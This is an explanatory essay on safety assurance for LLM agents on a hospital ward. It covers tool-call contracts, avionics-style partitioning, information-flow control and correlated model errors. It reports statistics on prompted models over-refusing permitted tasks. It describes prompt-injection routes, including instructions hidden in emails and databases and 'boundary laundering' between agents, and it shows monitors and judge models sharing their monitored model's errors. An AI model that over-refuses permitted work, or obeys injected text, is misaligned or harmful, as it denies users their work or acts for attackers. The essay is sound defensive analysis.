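ContrAgent checks a language model's tool calls against contracts. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe and test it in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Two of the three work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software, so independent tests would be valuable.

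ContrAgent records a session as a *trace*, an ordered list of the agent's actions. It applies simple tests to each action, such as whether the agent called a particular tool or whether an amount exceeds a limit. Its contracts combine these tests in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about order that uses operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One example contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the software blocks the call before the refund tool runs.

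ContrAgent translates the assumption and the guarantee into separate *finite automata*, simple machines that move from one state to another as each action arrives. It uses them to give each contract one of three values:

| Value | During the session | When the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE (1) | No possible continuation could satisfy the assumption | The assumption did not hold |
| FAIL (0) | The assumption could still hold, but no continuation could satisfy the guarantee | The assumption held and the guarantee did not |
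| ACTIVE (e) | Any other case | Both held |

Suppose the ward's builder lets an agent send orders to the pharmacy. The agent's contract assumes that a doctor stays signed in throughout. It guarantees that the agent sends nothing before the doctor approves it and files a copy of everything it sends. If the agent tries to send an unapproved order, the contract's value becomes FAIL and the software blocks the call. If the agent sends an approved order without filing a copy, the value stays ACTIVE because the agent can still file one, and becomes FAIL only if the session ends before it does. If the doctor's login expires, the value becomes IDLE. In the basic theory the agent then has no obligations, but ContrAgent also blocks events that permanently break an assumption, which is safer for a hospital.

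Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The procedures allowed some tasks and forbade others.

| Set-up | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
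| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The contracts helped most when procedures were long. With ten or more constraints, the prompted model completed 18% of allowed tasks because it refused too often, while the model with ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked 45% of forbidden tasks and ContrAgent blocked 98%. A builder can therefore replace the model without losing this protection, though the share of allowed tasks completed fell to 68%.

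The protection covers only rules that somebody has turned into contracts. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, the contracts detected 75.1% of them. The researchers attribute almost all the misses to gaps in the contract library rather than errors in evaluating the contracts. The live figure of 98% may therefore be too optimistic for a ward whose builder has overlooked some rules.

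They also replayed runs from AgentDojo, a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. Across 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% and blocked 0.8% of legitimate work. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, the rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. Other defences achieved lower rates, including 6.84% for a filter that removes unneeded tools, but that filter took about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent. ContrAgent also had an advantage because Xiao and colleagues used the benchmark's reference answers to determine which recipients were legitimate, whereas a hospital would have to compile its own list of legitimate recipients.

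Builders can also check recorded sessions against the same contracts. In τ²-bench, another customer-service test, Claude 3.7 reached the correct result in all four attempts on between 25% and 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required it to follow 37 policy rules every time, its score fell to zero in all three domains. Most of the drop came from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without it, the scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. Builders should therefore record which hazard each clause prevents, so that violations of minor rules don't obscure dangerous ones.

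### Letting software enforce the guarantee

The builder already enforces a role's limits in software where possible. In addition to restricting the tools a role may use, the builder can have software enforce any guarantee that it can check before an action takes effect. For example, if software blocks every order above the dose limit, the builder should allocate the dose-limit guarantee to that software and verify it there.

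Enforcement works much better for prohibitions than for duties. Software can stop an agent from sending an unapproved order, but it can't make the agent produce a correct one. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it returns an explanation and, where possible, a suggested next step. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, completion of allowed tasks fell from 90% to 83% because the model didn't retry after a block when it could have. Ordinary software should perform any duty that is simple enough. For example, the ward's software could file the copy of each order itself.

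An agent's use of time and money is also easy to measure. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Nobody had set a budget or a condition for stopping. The paper proposes a contract with seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. Software tracks consumption while the contract is active and ends the contract when the agent succeeds, breaches a limit, runs out of time or is cancelled.

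Ye and Tan require delegated budgets to total no more than the parent's budget. This rule would suit the ward's summariser, which can start up to four copies of itself. Suppose it has a budget of 300,000 tokens (fragments of text). If each copy could use 100,000, the four could use 400,000 while each stayed within its limit. Under the rule, the summariser could give each copy 60,000 and keep 60,000 for merging the results. Ye and Tan report no violations in their tests, and a 90% reduction in token use in workflows that repeat a step. A call's token use can be measured only after it finishes, so the builder should leave a margin for the last call. A budget also doesn't measure the quality of the summary.

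Before enforcing a guarantee, engineers need to know which guarantee the rest of the system requires. Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and Yu (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive this guarantee automatically for systems that use a neural network for perception. They leave the network out, analyse a model of everything else, and calculate the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Engineers can use this assumption to test the network or to monitor its outputs in service. The paper's example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a network's estimates of its position and heading.

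On the ward, this kind of analysis could reveal that the dose-limit software needs the dose in milligrams. It would be less useful for finding a misread note, because engineers can describe mathematically how an aircraft moves after a steering command but have no comparable model for working out which dose a doctor intended.

### Probabilities along a chain of roles

For clauses that software cannot enforce, the builder can state a probability, such as at most 1 wrong order in 1,000. The next element's assumption then holds only most of the time. If A is its assumption and G its guarantee, then:

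P(G) ≥ P(A) × P(G | A)

The ward's checker is required to miss at most 1 in 100 of the extractor's wrong orders. Suppose it achieves this whenever it receives all the relevant parts of the patient's record, but it receives them for only 97 in 100 of those orders. The builder can then rely on it to catch only 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96%, of the wrong orders, so it could miss almost 4 in 100. Because the extractor makes about one error a day, a wrong order could reach a patient about every 25 days instead of every 100.

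The loss also grows with the number of roles that must all succeed. If the builder knows only each role's failure rate, the safe calculation is to add the rates:

P(all guarantees hold) ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + ... + fₙ)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the failure rates of the *n* roles. The table gives this minimum, with the result for independent failures in brackets.

| Roles in the chain | Each works 95% of the time | Each works 99% | Each works 99.9% |
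|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% (85.7%) | 97% (97.0%) | 99.7% (99.7%) |
| 10 | 50% (59.9%) | 90% (90.4%) | 99.0% (99.0%) |
| 20 | 0% (35.8%) | 80% (81.8%) | 98.0% (98.0%) |

If each role in a chain of 20 is right 95% of the time, the chain as a whole has no useful guarantee. This applies when every role has to be right, such as when a later role relies on an earlier role's summary. A checker that catches another role's errors improves the result, though less than expected if both tend to make the same errors.

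Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose building a whole safety case this way. In their example, a care robot has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if needed. One layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot moves. Another checks current conditions and finds that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. A third controls speed and force as the robot moves. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. They argue that no single check can replace all three, because the information needed for each becomes available at a different time.

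That argument is convincing for a robot. The ward has no moving parts to control, but some of its checks must also happen after launch. The builder can test a prompt before launch, but software can check how recently a patient was weighed only when an order arrives.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the calculation with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. Without any assumption about how failures are related, these rates imply that the system is safe at least 77% of the time. The figure would be 78.7% if failures were independent, and 85.7% if each layer screened out cases that would have been difficult for the next, raising the later rates to 94% and 96%. Screening can also lower the later rates, as when a doctor's review leaves mainly the difficult errors. The builder therefore has to measure each role on what the previous steps pass to it.

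One formula in the paper adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together and wrongly presents the result, 83.0%, as a minimum. That figure is a maximum, and the paper's exact calculation from the same data gives 82.6%. An assessor who used the formula as a minimum would overstate the system's safety.

The rates are also hard to estimate. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of an agent's work depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical methods that assume independent samples don't apply. The extractor avoids much of this problem because it handles each note in a separate call.

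### What contracts over actions cannot check

The main objection to contracts like ContrAgent's is that they check what a model does but not the meaning of what it writes. Xiao and colleagues accept this limitation and say that harmful free text needs a separate check. Of the AgentDojo attacks that their contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of these worked through the agent's written reply. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent sessions, the contracts detected 87% of the unsafe sessions. The ones they missed were unsafe because of their meaning rather than the procedure the agent followed.

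Xiao and colleagues concentrate on tool calls because they hold that a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through them, and because some calls are irreversible. That is reasonable for an agent that issues refunds, but on the ward people act on the text itself. A misleading reply can lead a patient to stop taking a vital medicine without the model calling any tool. The summariser can omit an allergy, and the checker can open the correct record and still approve a dangerous order. A contract over actions can require the checker to open the record, but it can't establish that the model interpreted the record correctly.

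The objection is therefore correct about the ward's most serious failures, but the builder can let software check some of the meaning. The extractor could return each value with the exact words it took from the note. Software could then confirm that those words occur in the note and contain the dose in the order. This would catch a change from 10 mg to 15 mg that stays within the dose limit, unless 15 also appears in the quoted words. It would not catch a misread abbreviation, because the quotation would still match the note. It would also reject some correct orders, such as one where the doctor wrote "half a gram", unless the software could convert the wording.

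With that addition, the extractor's contract combines clauses that need different kinds of support:

| Clause | Type | How the builder supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor on the ward wrote the note, in at most 500 characters | Assumption | Software checks before calling the model |
| The note is in the right patient's file | Assumption | The doctor confirms the patient's name when approving the order |
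| The drug is on the hospital's list and the dose is in milligrams | Guarantee | Software rejects any other order |
| The dose matches the words quoted from the note | Guarantee | Software compares them |
| At most 1 order in 1,000 differs from what the doctor meant | Guarantee | Tests on real notes estimate the rate, and the doctor reviews each order |

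## Keeping roles that share one model from interfering

The extractor's contract covers what it does with a doctor's note, but the same model also answers patients. If a patient types "my doctor doubled my warfarin to 10 mg" and that sentence reaches the extractor, the extractor could turn it into an order that no doctor wrote. The roles also share one account with the supplier, so a burst of long summaries could delay urgent orders. Aircraft makers faced a similar problem when they moved several functions onto one computer, and part of their solution applies here.

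### One computer for several aircraft functions

Each major function of an airliner, such as the autopilot or flight management, traditionally had its own computer. The functions shared so little that faults rarely spread between them, but the hardware was expensive. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, Rushby (1999) counts as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large airliner. *Integrated modular avionics* (IMA) instead runs several functions on a shared computer.

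Sharing a computer gives faults new ways to spread between functions. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. If engineers can't rule out such effects, they have to develop every function on the computer to the level of the most critical one, since a fault in level D software could disable a level A function. *Partitioning*, the set of mechanisms that stop functions on a shared resource from affecting each other, lets engineers develop each function to its own level. The partitioning mechanisms must be developed to at least the level of the most critical function they protect.

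Rushby's standard is that a partitioned computer should keep faults from spreading as effectively as an ideal system in which every function has its own processor and communication lines. Engineers can't test software on an imaginary system, so he also gives a practical version, which requires software in one partition to behave and perform the same whatever the software in the other partitions does. Engineers can then test a function with the other partitions empty and rely on the results once those partitions are in use.

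Under the software standard DO-178B, engineers could either prevent breaches of partitioning or isolate them. Its successor, DO-178C, dropped the words "or isolated", so detecting a breach and limiting the damage is no longer enough.

### Separating memory and time

ARINC 653 is the main standard for partitioned operating systems in aircraft. The engineers who integrate the system decide how much memory and processor time each partition gets, and which partitions may exchange messages. In the usual design, which Rushby describes, the computer then enforces those decisions step by step:

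1. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, tells the processor's memory hardware which addresses the next partition may use.
2. The kernel restores the partition's saved working values so that it resumes where it stopped, or restarts it from a standard state.
3. While the partition runs, the hardware checks every memory access and blocks any that fall outside the permitted addresses.
4. When the partition's time is up, a timer interrupts it and the kernel takes back control, even if the program is stuck in a loop.

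Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example schedule in which one partition needs 1 millisecond in every 5, another needs 2 in every 6, and a third needs 3 in every 10. The schedule repeats every 30 milliseconds, the least common multiple of 5, 6 and 10. In that time the partitions run six, five and three times, using 25 milliseconds and leaving 5 spare. If the third partition runs late, it can't take time that belongs to the first.

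Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes a warning that compliance with ARINC 653 must not be taken to assure robust partitioning. Many ARINC 653 systems still allocate some resources while running, according to *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023), although several commercial ones fix the allocation at build time.

Processors with several cores make separation harder. Partitions on different cores run at the same time and compete for shared resources such as memory, so one can slow another without touching its data. A schedule that isolates partitions on one core does not prevent this, as Rapita Systems explains. The delay matters because engineers have to know the longest time a program can take. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) sets objectives for such processors, and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is substantially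 identical, according to Green Hills Software, another supplier to the industry. Neither document is mandatory, but EASA requires any alternative method to ensure an equivalent level of safety.

### The same mechanisms for a shared model

A model's weights don't change in use, so nothing from one call reaches the next unless software includes it in the next request. The builder can therefore keep roles apart by controlling the *context*, which is all the text the model receives in one call, and anything else the roles could share.

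| In the aircraft | With a shared model | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each partition | A new context for each call, containing only that role's prompt and inputs | The extractor never receives the patient's conversation |
| Private stored data | A separate store for anything a role saves between calls | The answerer's saved facts stay out of the extractor's requests |
| Control of access to devices | Separate credentials and tools for each role | The answerer's account can't write to records or orders |
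| Fixed time slots | A reserved share of calls and processing for each role | Summaries can't use up the calls reserved for orders |
| Permitted message channels | Software that passes on only agreed fields | The checker receives the order, not the extractor's whole reply |

Starting each call in a new context resembles restarting a partition from a standard state. When roles share a context, they can interfere with each other even if nobody intends harm. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) installed two apps on a system built around GPT-4. One app had instructions for the model to write imaginative fiction, and the other had instructions for it to diagnose symptoms objectively. When both sets of instructions shared a context, a user who reported fatigue and pain received a mixture of story and diagnosis. When the apps were isolated, the user received only the diagnosis.

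Suppose the supplier allows the hospital 60 calls a minute. On a busy morning doctors write 300 orders an hour, so extraction and checking together need about 10 calls a minute. A long summary takes five calls if the summariser starts four copies of itself. If 12 doctors open long records in the same minute, their summaries use all 60 calls and the orders have to wait. The builder could set a quota that reserves 20 calls a minute for orders, twice the average need, and leaves 40 for summaries and patients' questions. Like a fixed time slot on an aircraft, the reservation wastes capacity when few orders arrive.

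Reserving calls doesn't control how quickly replies arrive, because the supplier's other customers may be using the same hardware. Similarly, a partition on a multicore processor can get its full share of time and still run slowly. When replies are late, doctors on the ward may have to type structured orders by hand, as they would during an outage.

### How a patient's sentence could reach the extractor

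The sentence about warfarin could reach the extractor by four routes:

- **Shared conversation.** If the builder kept one long conversation per patient for all the roles, the model would still have the sentence in front of it when it extracted the next order. A new context for each call prevents this.
- **Shared memory.** The answerer might save "takes warfarin 10 mg" among facts that every role reads. Separate stores prevent this.
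- **Shared credentials.** If all roles used one account, the answerer might be able to write the sentence into the doctor's notes. Separate accounts prevent this, provided that the answerer's account has no permission to write there.
- **The doctor's note.** A doctor might paste the patient's message into a note that reads "Patient says 'my doctor doubled my warfarin to 10 mg'. Continue warfarin." The note doesn't order a particular dose, so the extractor should answer "unable to extract", but it may take 10 mg from the quotation.

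Ordinary software can close the first three routes whatever the patient types. The fourth is harder to close because doctors have good reasons to quote patients, and the extractor has to read doctors' notes. The note screen could put pasted messages in a separate field, and the software could leave that field out of the extractor's request. But if the doctor retypes the message, the software can't tell whose words they are. The ward then depends on the doctor noticing the wrong dose when approving the order, and on the later checks.

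Telling the extractor to ignore quotations would help less, because models often fail to apply restrictions in their prompts, as Mu and colleagues found.

### Tracking where text came from

The separate field for pasted messages is a small example of *information-flow control*, in which software labels each piece of data and restricts where it can go. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality rules, which keep sensitive data from people who aren't allowed to see it, from integrity rules, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs. For example, a confidentiality rule stops one patient from seeing another's record, and an integrity rule stops a patient's remark from setting a dose.

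CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents, applies both. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. One copy of the model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. Another copy reads untrusted text, such as emails, but has no tools. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter uses a policy to allow or deny the call based on those labels.

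Suppose a nurse asks an agent to find a patient's latest blood test and send it to the patient's consultant. The planning copy writes a program with those two steps before the agent opens the record. Text in the record can't add a third step, but it could still supply the wrong address. The policy can prevent this by accepting only addresses from the hospital's staff directory.

The ward's extractor already has the first of these protections, because code controls when it runs and what happens to its reply. A stray sentence can change only the contents of the order, so for this role the builder gains more from labels on text than from a planning model.

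### What separation costs

Separating apps that seldom need each other reduces performance only slightly. In IsolateGPT, each app has its own instance of the model, its own memory and its own process on the computer. A central hub passes each app the data it needs. Apps can't contact each other directly, so ordinary software carries their messages in declared formats, with the user's permission. Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with an otherwise similar system without isolation. Both systems got every task right when apps worked alone or side by side, and both scored 0.95 when apps had to cooperate. Isolation added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the queries.

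However, the design depends heavily on people. Software can check that a message contains a date or a whole number, but it can't reliably detect instructions in free text, so IsolateGPT relies on the user to screen free-text messages. On the ward, that would add another review task with the same limits on time and attention as the others. The builder should prefer messages that software can check completely.

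Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary more. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as having "comparable task performance" to an unprotected agent. But in *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran it with GPT-5.2 on 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on, because the policies were so strict that many tasks became impossible.

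Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 runs with its checks always on. It enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison is not quite even. It can also *endorse* data, deliberately accepting an untrusted value for a purpose that normally requires a trusted one. The model must write these exceptions into its program before it sees any outside data. Without this option, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. These figures are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, but they suggest that a few explicit exceptions can recover much of the work lost to the checks.

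Planning in advance can stop agents from completing tasks, even with no policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using systems in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialised ones. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because an agent discovered a necessary step only after seeing a result, when its program was already fixed. The completion rate should fall less for the ward's roles, since their steps rarely change from one order to the next.

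### Why isolating each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a system can leak even when every agent is properly isolated. In their example, a coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent, summarises it, and writes to a messaging agent, "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary. The messaging agent treats the whole message as an instruction from its user, so any instruction hidden in the database now looks trustworthy. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*.

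The remedy gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent plans only from the instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. This lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. In a separate security test, it reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. In the same test, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without isolation, so a rate of zero doesn't prove that no attack could succeed.

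The ward would make the same mistake if its software built the checker's request by joining the prompt, the order and a patient's message into one string, because nothing would reliably mark where the instructions end. The tracking software can fail in a similar way. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could lose the "untrusted" label when a program inserted a value into longer text.

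To rule out such errors, they built an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that changing untrusted data cannot change a trusted result, except through explicit endorsements. The change may still affect whether the program finishes. This guarantee closely resembles Rushby's requirement that partitions not affect each other. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* had already used the underlying mathematics, which comes from computer security, to evaluate aircraft computers. The proof covers the software around the model and does not show that the model's answers are correct.

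Labels can also spread too far. If software gives every output the labels of all its inputs, one patient's message in a 400-page record makes the whole summary count as untrusted. Researchers call this *label creep*. *Sightline* (2026) reduces it by estimating which inputs affected an output and keeping only their labels. It removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods in the comparison, although the difference from one of them was not statistically significant. It also kept almost all the labels that mattered in its attack tests. This makes it useful for reducing false alarms, but because it can lose a label that matters, it doesn't provide the prevention that DO-178C requires.

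### Where the aircraft precedent stops

Partitioning separates programs as they run, but Rushby makes clear that it is not meant to protect functions from the failure of their shared processor, which engineers handle by duplicating functions on other processors. Separate contexts likewise can't stop the extractor and the checker from misreading the same abbreviation, because all the ward's roles share one model's weights.

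The other limit comes from communication the builder wants. Rushby points out that aircraft functions are seldom completely independent, so a standard that forbids all influence needs an exception for intended messages. He advises engineers to verify a receiving partition on the assumption that the sender may write anything into their shared buffer. This is practical for an altitude reading, which software can compare with known limits, but much harder for a page of text, where a false statement may look just like a true one.

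On the ward, the summariser reads patients' messages as part of the record. If it reports "warfarin 10 mg" from a patient's message as the prescribed dose, the doctor may write a new order for 10 mg. The extractor then receives a genuine doctor's note and copies it correctly. The error has crossed three permitted connections without breaching any partition, and nothing in the note shows that the dose came from a patient.

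Some tasks require the system to act on what a document says. Randori's only two security failures in 1,296 runs came from one such task, in which the user asked it to pay whatever a text file specified and somebody had changed the file. CaMeL's original evaluation ran into the same case. Garby and colleagues regard it as a general limit of information-flow control, since tracking where text came from doesn't show whether its contents are right. The same limit applies to every note the ward's extractor reads, so its builder still needs the error limits and reviews set out earlier.

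The builder can reduce this exposure by passing fixed fields between roles instead of free text wherever possible. An order with five fields leaves little room for a stray instruction, and software can check each field. Summaries have to remain text, but the software could put patients' statements under a separate heading, so that a doctor can see which doses nobody on the staff has confirmed.

### Evidence an assessor should ask for

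An assessor should start with a list of everything the roles share, including accounts, stored data, tools, call limits and the model itself. The list should also show every permitted path from one role to another, what may travel along it and which software enforces those restrictions. The builder needs this information to justify a claim that a patient's words can't reach an order.

The most useful test compares the requests sent to the model rather than its replies, so it works even if the replies vary from run to run. The builder runs a day's 1,000 notes through the system, then changes every patient conversation and runs the same notes again. The extractor's 1,000 requests should be identical, character for character, apart from details such as the time. Any other difference means that the conversations affect the requests through a path the builder missed. Some of the notes should contain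 pasted messages, to check that the software leaves those messages out.

A test covers only the cases in it, so the assessor should also ask for a review of the code that assembles requests. This code is the ward's equivalent of a kernel, so it needs the assurance level of the most critical role it protects, even if it is only a few hundred lines long. Reviewers should look closely at every place where the code joins pieces of text, because labels are easily lost there.

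The builder should test tools and permissions and show the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. Engineers can sign in with the patient answerer's credentials and try to read another patient's record, change a note and send an order. The hospital's systems should refuse every attempt, whatever the model's prompt contains. The builder should also check the supplier's service, because a feature that remembers earlier conversations could reconnect roles that the builder has separated. The assessor should confirm that the builder has turned such features off and has a test that would detect them if they came back on.

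The builder should measure timing under the heaviest permitted load. With the summariser and the answerer at their limits, it sends 300 orders in an hour and records how long each takes. It should report the slowest replies as well as the average, because a fast average doesn't help a doctor whose urgent order is delayed.

Finally, the assessor should ask for a list of all exceptions, with the reason for each and who approved it. *SPA* notes that CaMeL's protection depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete, so one careless exception can defeat it. Where text has to pass between roles, the assessor should also see results from testing the receiving role on the sending role's real output, including its mistakes.

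## When one model fails in several roles at once

Separate contexts and accounts stop the ward's roles from interfering with each other, but the extractor and the checker still use the same weights. Suppose a doctor writes "qds", four times a day, and the model reads it as "qd", once a day. It may make that mistake when it extracts the order, and again when it compares the order with the note in the patient's record. If it makes the mistake both times, the patient gets a quarter of the intended medicine. Engineers call it a *common failure* when one cause defeats two or more functions that they expected to fail separately.

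### What a shared error costs the ward

The ward's budget lets one wrong order reach a patient every 100 days, on the assumption that the checker misses only 1 in 100 of the extractor's errors. Suppose the builder tested the checker on invented errors, and it actually misses 30% of the real ones. The extractor gets 1 order in 1,000 wrong, so the share of orders that reach patients wrong becomes:

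0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003

A wrong order now gets through about every three days, although both roles passed their tests.

Even a small overlap between the extractor's errors and the checker's matters. If the checker repeats a share *c* of the extractor's errors and misses 1% of the rest, its miss rate is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01.

| Share of errors the checker repeats | Miss rate | Days between wrong orders |
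|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 17 |
| 30% | 30.7% | 3 |

### Two lower assurance levels in place of one high one

Aviation engineers rely on independence when they assign assurance levels. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on system safety for large aircraft, says that no single failure may be catastrophic. It also tells analysts to consider common causes and mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. If two independent elements would both have to fail to cause the harm, engineers may develop one or both to a lower level than a single element would need. Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, set out the options for the committee then drafting ARP4754A, the predecessor of ARP4754B:

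| Worst effect of joint failure | One element alone | Two independent elements, option 1 | Two independent elements, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the other at C or higher | Both at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the other at D or higher | Both at C |

If an element's own failure would be worse, the element takes the level for that failure. Engineers must still integrate the elements at the top level, and they can't keep splitting a level A element until four level C elements replace it. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the current edition keeps the general principles and leaves the detailed steps to a companion document, ARP4761A.

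The guidance distinguishes two kinds of independence. Two elements have *functional independence* if they perform different functions from different requirements, so one mistaken requirement does not affect both. They have *independence of development* if engineers designed and built them differently, so one design mistake or faulty tool does not affect both.

Extraction and checking can reasonably be called functionally independent, but they were not developed independently, because the supplier trained a single set of weights for both. Under the rules that Beland describes, an element shared by two functions must meet the level required for their worst joint failure. If that failure were catastrophic, the model would need level A, just as it would if the ward had no checker. EASA does not currently accept any machine learning at that level.

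Testing the model more thoroughly does not restore independence. In the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, the aviation authorities of Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada distinguish error *minimisation*, which makes design mistakes less likely, from error *tolerance*, which limits the harm from those that remain. The authorities expect both for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and warn that a monitor must not be vulnerable to the same development error as the function it monitors.

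They also tell applicants not to put probabilities on development errors. The difficulty, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, is that experiments can't show that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require. The ward's target is much less strict, and its extractor makes about one error a day, so the builder can collect those errors and count how many the checker misses.

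### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers tested a similar idea long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on a million more, and a heavily tested 28th program supplied the correct answers.

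Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Some of these failures involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

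Their counts can also be used to estimate how well a second program would have worked as a checker. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test about 1.8% of the time. That is about 35 times the rate for independent failures, but not far above the 1% that the ward allows its checker. Knight and Leveson did not reject the method, and cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications.

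Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if one model writes every version, the versions all have the same author, unlike Knight and Leveson's programs.

### Errors that language models have in common

Language models seem to share errors more often than those programs did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

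| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A better model may therefore help the ward less than its builder expects. If a new version halves the extractor's errors but raises the share that the checker misses from 30% to 60%, just as many wrong orders reach patients.

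Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied models as judges, a role close to the ward's checker. They asked 39 models 8,707 questions, and nine judge models marked the written answers without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model by how much more their answers agreed than their accuracies alone would produce.

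Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for accuracy weakened the relationship, but it remained significant for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish cause. Like Kim and colleagues, they measured similarity using multiple-choice questions, and suppliers have since replaced most of the models in both studies. The figures give the ward's builder a reason to measure shared errors, but the builder shouldn't use them as estimates for a current model reading doctors'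 notes.

### How much another supplier's model helps

In the leaderboard data, using another company's model reduced agreement on errors only slightly. After adjusting for accuracy and some other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

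Those comparisons involve two different models, whereas the ward uses the same one twice. Two closely related Llama models are a better guide to the ward's current design. When both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Switching from a closely related model to an unrelated one could therefore help much more than the company figures suggest.

Suppose the checker misreads half of the notes that the extractor misread, and flags every order that differs from its own reading. If the two make the same mistake on 97% of the notes they both misread, the checker approves about 49% of the wrong orders, or one every two days. If they make the same mistake on 60%, it approves 30%, or one every three days. An unrelated model might also misread fewer of the extractor's misread notes, which would reduce wrong approvals further. To meet the ward's target at the 60% rate, the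 checker could misread only 1 in 60 of the notes that the extractor misread.

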